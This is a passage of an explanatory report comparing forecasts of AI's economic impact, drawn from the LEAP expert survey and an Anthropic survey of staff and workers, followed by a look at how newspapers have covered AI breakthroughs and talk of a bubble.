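- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
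- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can finish years of research in months or days.

In the scenarios, an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios don't specify how many people use AI. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth.

| Group | Slow, 2025–29 | Moderate, 2025–29 | Rapid, 2025–29 | Overall, 2025–29 | Rapid, 2045–49 |
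|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 4.5% |

All four groups thought rapid progress was the least likely scenario. The public gave this scenario the highest chance, at 18%, although it expected less than experts did on most of LEAP's specific questions. AI experts gave it 16%, economists 14% and superforecasters 13%.

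The LEAP experts' figure of 23% for rapid progress by 2030 came from a similar question, but panelists were predicting what share of the panel would choose each scenario when the time came, so it isn't strictly a probability. A panelist could answer 23% for "rapid" while being certain that another scenario would get more votes.

The scenarios differ little before 2030 because the forecasts cover growth from 2025 to 2029, while AI might not reach the abilities described until the end of 2030. More surprisingly, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in 2045–49, even if AI had surpassed people at most tasks some 15 years earlier. The American economy grew by about 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973 without such technology, although its population was growing faster then.

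Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The comparison with older technologies assumes that AI which can do most human work won't do much of the work of adoption, and Patel disputes this.

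An extra percentage point of growth still adds up over a long period. By the economists' figures, the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 with rapid AI progress than under their overall forecast ($54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion). The overall forecast was already fairly optimistic, since eight of nine official and private forecasts for 2025–29 put annual growth between 1.9% and 2.1%.

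### Do people disagree about AI or about the economy?

Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Economists' forecasts fit this conclusion, as their median rises by only 1.3 percentage points between the slow and rapid scenarios. Within the rapid scenario alone, the middle 80% of the probability in their combined forecasts runs from 1.2% to 6.4%.

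Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in experts' growth forecasts for 2030 and found that about 79% came from each expert's own uncertainty within a scenario. Another 16% came from experts disagreeing about the same scenario, and only 5% from differences between scenarios. That last share is small partly because few experts thought rapid progress was likely.

Anthropic's survey seems to suggest the opposite. Sacher and colleagues found that staff and American workers saw a very similar link between AI doing more of their own job and higher unemployment. They differed mainly in how much they expected AI to be able to do. Unemployment was 4.2% at the time. Most staff expected it to be above 12% in 2030, while most workers expected about 8% or less.

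Both findings can be right, because Karger and colleagues compared experts with one another and Anthropic compared its staff with the public. Anthropic's results also include some disagreement about effects, specifically how useful people find AI now. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of other Americans said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less.

Neither survey is a reliable guide to what experts in general believe. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, though weighting the economists' responses to match everyone invited made little difference. When LEAP asked a shorter version of the same questions in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the figure in the main survey. The median growth forecast for that scenario was slightly lower than in the main survey, at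 3.0%.

### Breakthroughs and bubbles in the press

The expectations newspapers give readers depend a good deal on whom reporters quote. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) studied eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on companies' products, announcements and other initiatives. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

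*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) examined 30 years of articles in *The New York Times*. Coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though worries about jobs and about losing control of AI became more common towards the end of that period. The study was finished before ChatGPT existed, so it can't show whether the press has expected too much or too little since 2022. It also didn't measure how often forecasts came with a date or a probability.

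Coverage of Anthropic's survey shows how headlines can change the forecast readers see. NDTV's headline contrasted the views of the company's staff with the public's. The headlines on TecnoAndroid and IT之家 gave only the staff's view, although both articles also reported the public's, and TecnoAndroid discussed the conflict of interest. Anyone who read only those two headlines would have missed the public's more sceptical view, though three articles are too few to represent the press as a whole.

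Individual reports have been badly wrong in both directions. In July 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy had shown the beginnings of a computer that it expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. The Navy expected to have a first machine that could read and write in about a year. The computer was the perceptron, an early neural network, and it took more than half a century for later neural networks to write well.

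The claim in late summer 2025 that AI had stalled, which Schrittwieser criticised, underestimated its progress. According to Todd, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had predicted advances in mathematics that July, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". The advances came within about 15 months.

Many commentators were also calling the industry a bubble. Continued progress doesn't show whether they were right, because investors can pay too much for companies whose technology keeps improving and whose sales beat forecasts. British railway shares, for example, crashed in the late 1840s, but the railways kept growing for decades.
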